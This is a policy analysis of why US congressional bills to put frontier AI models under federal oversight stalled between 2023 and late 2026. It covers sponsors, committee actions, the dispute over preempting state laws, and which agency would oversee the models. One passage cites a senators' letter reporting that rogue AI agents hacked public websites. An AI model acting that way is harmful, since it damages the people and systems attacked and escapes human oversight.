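By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed a bill giving a federal agency power over frontier models. The bills that came closest would have given the Commerce Department a lighter role than the Romney group wanted, and they got no further than committee.

| Proposal | Overseer | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | New independent body | Publication, September 8, 2023 |
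| S. 3312 (Thune and Klobuchar) | Commerce, with NIST | Committee report to the Senate, December 18, 2024 |
| S. 4178 (Future of AI Innovation Act) | NIST | Committee approval, July 31, 2024 |
| S. 5616 (Romney group) | New office in Commerce | Introduction, December 19, 2024 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy | Introduction, September 29, 2025 |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | CAISI, in Commerce | Committee approval, June 25, 2026 |
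| FRONTIER Act, July version | New under secretary in Commerce | Introduction, July 23, 2026, with no floor vote |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce, with CAISI | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Introduction, December 3, 2026 |

### The framework and the Romney group's bill

Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023, but it never appeared. The closest thing to a successor is S. 2938, which came two years later and left licensing for the energy secretary to consider.

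Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced one part of the framework as a short bill in June 2023. It would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The bill created no agency and required no license, so neither can explain why it failed.

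The Romney group did write a full bill, but it lapsed 15 days after its introduction, on the day Romney left the Senate. The other four sponsors stayed and could have introduced it again. If they did, it attracted little attention. Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious frontier AI bills they counted as under consideration in December 2026.

### The lighter bills that left committee

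John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3312 in November 2023. The bill would have given NIST mainly research and advisory work. NIST would have studied how to show whether a person or an AI system had made a piece of content, and how to detect unexpected behavior in AI systems. It would also have recommended safeguards for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

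For the most sensitive uses, such as running critical infrastructure, companies would have assessed their own risks and certified that they met Commerce's standards. The department could have penalized violations. But the bill sorted AI systems by use, much as IBM's Christina Montgomery had suggested in 2023, and had no compute threshold. Our example company could therefore have released its general-purpose model without seeking approval.

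The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 on July 31, 2024. Maria Cantwell, then the committee's chair, reported it to the full Senate on December 18, the day before the Romney group introduced its own bill. The reported text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), lists eight sponsors, four from each party, but the bill never got a floor vote.

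Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 4178 in April 2024. The bill would have written the AI Safety Institute into law and had it develop voluntary standards and tests for AI. The Energy Department's laboratories would have helped run testbeds. The committee approved the bill on the same day as S. 3312 and Luján's TEST AI Act, which also paired NIST with the Energy Department. All three bills lapsed on January 3, 2025.

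In 2026, Young and Cantwell were still trying to give NIST's AI center, CAISI, a basis in law. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she cosponsored his S. 3952, which would do this and direct the center to develop voluntary testing standards. The House science committee had approved Obernolte's similar bill in June. Making CAISI permanent is a modest step that many members of both parties support, but the effort has taken more than two years and is not finished.

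### The request for a vote on S. 2938

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, although the bill would have the Department of Energy carry it out. Congressional records from December 2025 list Blumenthal as the only cosponsor and show no action on the bill since its introduction.

In their September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that groups of rogue AI agents had recently hacked into public websites, and argued that this had removed any remaining doubt about the damage such agents could do. Solender reported that the letter was one of several bipartisan efforts that gained attention after current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly warned about their companies' products.

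Hawley also described the bill as a modest change. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted to put "a little more process around it". That may have been a good way to approach Republicans who did not want to contradict Trump, but the leaders did not schedule a vote before the election.

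### The bills of 2026

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), but it has not had a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. That week the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers, which voters could see on their monthly bills, and then left for a recess that lasted until after the election.

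In the Senate, Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were working on a much stronger successor to S. 3312. Thune had become majority leader in January 2025, and Cruz now chaired the Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the draft. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

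On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 29, the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed and that his committee could now take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. The draft was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December.

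John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent on September 16 for a simpler bill, which would require an AI "kill switch" that the companies would control. He called a broader AI bill impossible before the election and probably impossible in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). His bill needed no overseer, which fits his 2023 advice to start small, but it has not become law either.

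The MONITOR Act was introduced 31 days before the end of this Congress on January 3, 2027, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Their sponsors are probably preparing for the next Congress.

### Did the bills run out of time?

Lack of time is a good explanation for why S. 5616 did not pass, since hardly any bill could pass in 15 days over Christmas. It does not explain the outcome for S. 3312, which had more than 13 months, or for S. 2938, which will have had 15 months when it lapses.

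The election left Congress less time to pass a law in 2026. House leaders gave no sign that they would keep members in Washington in September to work on AI (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). Obernolte himself doubted that a few extra weeks would produce a law. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs.

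But leaders could have found time for a law on frontier AI if it had been a high enough priority. Solender points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

### Who controlled the agenda?

As committee chair, Cruz could stop S. 2938 by never scheduling it. In the summer of 2026, he canceled a committee session on AI, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

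Control of the agenda does not fully explain why these proposals stalled, because the Thune-Klobuchar draft had the support of both the committee chair and Thune, the majority leader, who could have given it floor time whenever he liked. The negotiators lacked the bipartisan agreement they needed to reach 60 votes. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks.

Thune was more open to legislation than the other Republican leaders. He told reporters that guardrails for frontier models "make sense", though he wanted a light touch and worried about the race with China. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, despite the industry's warnings.

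House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. He acknowledged that Congress might "need to do something", but he opposed a moratorium on AI development because he thought the country would lose its lead over China. He also said that members of Congress were not the experts because they were not in the laboratories with the developers. Peter Welch had made a similar point in 2023 to argue for creating an expert agency.

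Trump went further and called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. On that view, Congress doesn't need to name an agency because the president can already use all of them.

No bill has reached Trump's desk, but his opposition probably gives Republican leaders little reason to schedule floor time for one he might veto. His opposition cannot explain the failures of 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Biden had already ordered developers to file reports, yet the framework did not become a bill and S. 3312 did not get a vote.

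### Did the industry stop them?

The industry has been divided. IBM lobbied against licensing, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft told senators in 2023 that they supported it. According to Solender, Trump complained in September 2026 that AI leaders were asking for rules that could bankrupt their own industry.

Companies may support regulation in public and work against a particular text in private. One of Reuters' sources for its report on the Senate draft was a lobbyist involved in the talks. Republicans also wanted companies to help write the rules. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, suggested that the industry first work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then turn some of the results into law. That approach gives companies a lot of influence over when Congress acts. But there is no public evidence that a company's opposition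 killed any of the main bills.

### The dispute over state laws

Congress has divided more openly over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, than over any question about agencies. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has passed almost nothing, so a weak federal law could leave people with less protection than they have now.

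In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November, Republicans were looking for support for new preemption language.

Obernolte and Trahan tried a narrower version in their June 2026 draft. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use the models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. But Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

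The compromise did not satisfy safety groups. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), who had supported S. 2938, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn the existing minimum of protection into a maximum, because states could no longer respond to new dangers. His group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little in exchange for the states' powers.

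The Senate had the same disagreement. Cruz said a federal standard would have to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, while Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Congress could in principle satisfy both by passing a strong standard that replaced the state laws, but many of the Republicans who wanted preemption also wanted light regulation.

On September 16, twenty organizations asked the Senate's leaders for a federal minimum that would leave states free to go further. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they also asked for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory independent audits. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

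The three bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. Under any of them, our example company might have to satisfy the Commerce Department and also follow stricter rules in California. Keeping those state laws removes the safety groups' main objection, but it may lose Republican votes. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not said publicly that preemption is why he has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

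### Were the proposed powers too strong?

The two Commerce bills of 2024 that left committee did not include a license or veto for frontier AI, and S. 5616, which included a veto, did not advance. This suggests that members find it easier to support research and voluntary standards than a power to stop a product.

The comparison is not a fair test, though, because S. 5616 had two weeks to find support, while S. 3312 and S. 4178 had months. The lead sponsor of S. 5616 was also leaving the Senate, whereas the sponsors of the other two bills included the chair of the committee that considered them. Even so, neither of those two bills reached the floor, although the powers they proposed were weaker.

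S. 2938 is a better indication of support because it had time to attract sponsors. It would give nobody a veto, but it would require developers to give the government access to their models, and it attracted far fewer sponsors than S. 3312. That requirement may have been enough to put senators off, though they may also have disliked the bill's study of nationalization or not paid attention to the bill.

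By late 2026, lawmakers had become more willing to propose stronger powers. Even the draft that Thune and Cruz were negotiating would have let the government block a model. Cantwell had supported voluntary testing standards earlier in the year, but her October framework called for continuous testing of frontier models by the government and outside groups, with independent audits. An aide said that penalties would be added when the framework became a bill. NIST would write the standards under both of her plans.

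### What changes in January?

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They take over on January 3 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*) and will then choose which bills get hearings and votes.

Even if every Democrat in the next Congress supports a bill, it will still need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Trump will be president for that entire Congress, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans with full attendance.

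In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a reason to write a light law that the administration could accept. In Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, said Democrats could get around a veto threat by attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, or that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He thought a law was much more likely than people expected.

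The new majority also has to decide which of its committees will handle AI legislation. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly. Ted Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled one out. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. Such a dispute could delay a bill regardless of which agency it names.

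### Did the choice of agency decide any bill's fate?

There is no public evidence that the choice of agency determined what happened to these bills. Bills with similar powers but different agencies had similar results. Among those that relied on voluntary standards or testing, S. 4178 centered on NIST and the TEST AI Act gave Energy a larger role, and the same committee approved both on the same day. Among those with mandatory duties, S. 5616 named Commerce and S. 2938 named Energy, and neither got a committee vote. The results match the strength of the powers more closely than the choice of agency, though the bills also differed in timing and sponsorship.

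The critics' arguments also suggest that the choice of agency was not their main objection. The twenty organizations that wrote to the Senate in September wanted "the government" to set standards but did not name a department. Safety groups attacked the June draft over state laws, not over its reliance on CAISI, and nobody bought advertisements against the Department of Energy.

The Senate talks come closest to an exception, because Stan describes a fight over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models and verify the results, while Cruz had spoken of a role for "independent judges". The dispute seems to have been about whether testers should work for the government, and Congress could have it whichever department housed the regulator. It may well have helped to stall the draft, but the negotiators have not said so.

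Trahan told an audience in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". This explains why she chose Commerce, but it does not show that the choice led anyone to vote or refuse to vote.

The Nvidia scandal in November did not stop Schiff from choosing the Commerce Department to oversee frontier AI. Records showed that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. On November 23, Jeffries accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department of a "corrupt abuse of power". Ten days later, Schiff introduced a bill that would give the department the power to approve frontier models. Schiff may expect a different secretary by the time a law takes effect, or may think the alternatives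 are worse.

The choice of agency could also have affected a bill's progress without leaving a public record. A committee chair might ignore a bill because it would strengthen a department that another committee oversees. S. 2938 is a possible case, since the Commerce Committee would be giving a large program to the Energy Department. But the committee had approved a role for the department in 2024, and Cruz has not cited committee jurisdiction as a reason for not acting on the bill.

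A committee vote on an amendment that changed only the agency would be better evidence, as would a senator's offer to support S. 2938 if Hawley and Blumenthal moved the program to CAISI. Letters between committee chairs or notes from the Thune-Klobuchar talks could also show whether a bill lost support because of a dispute over which department should be in charge.
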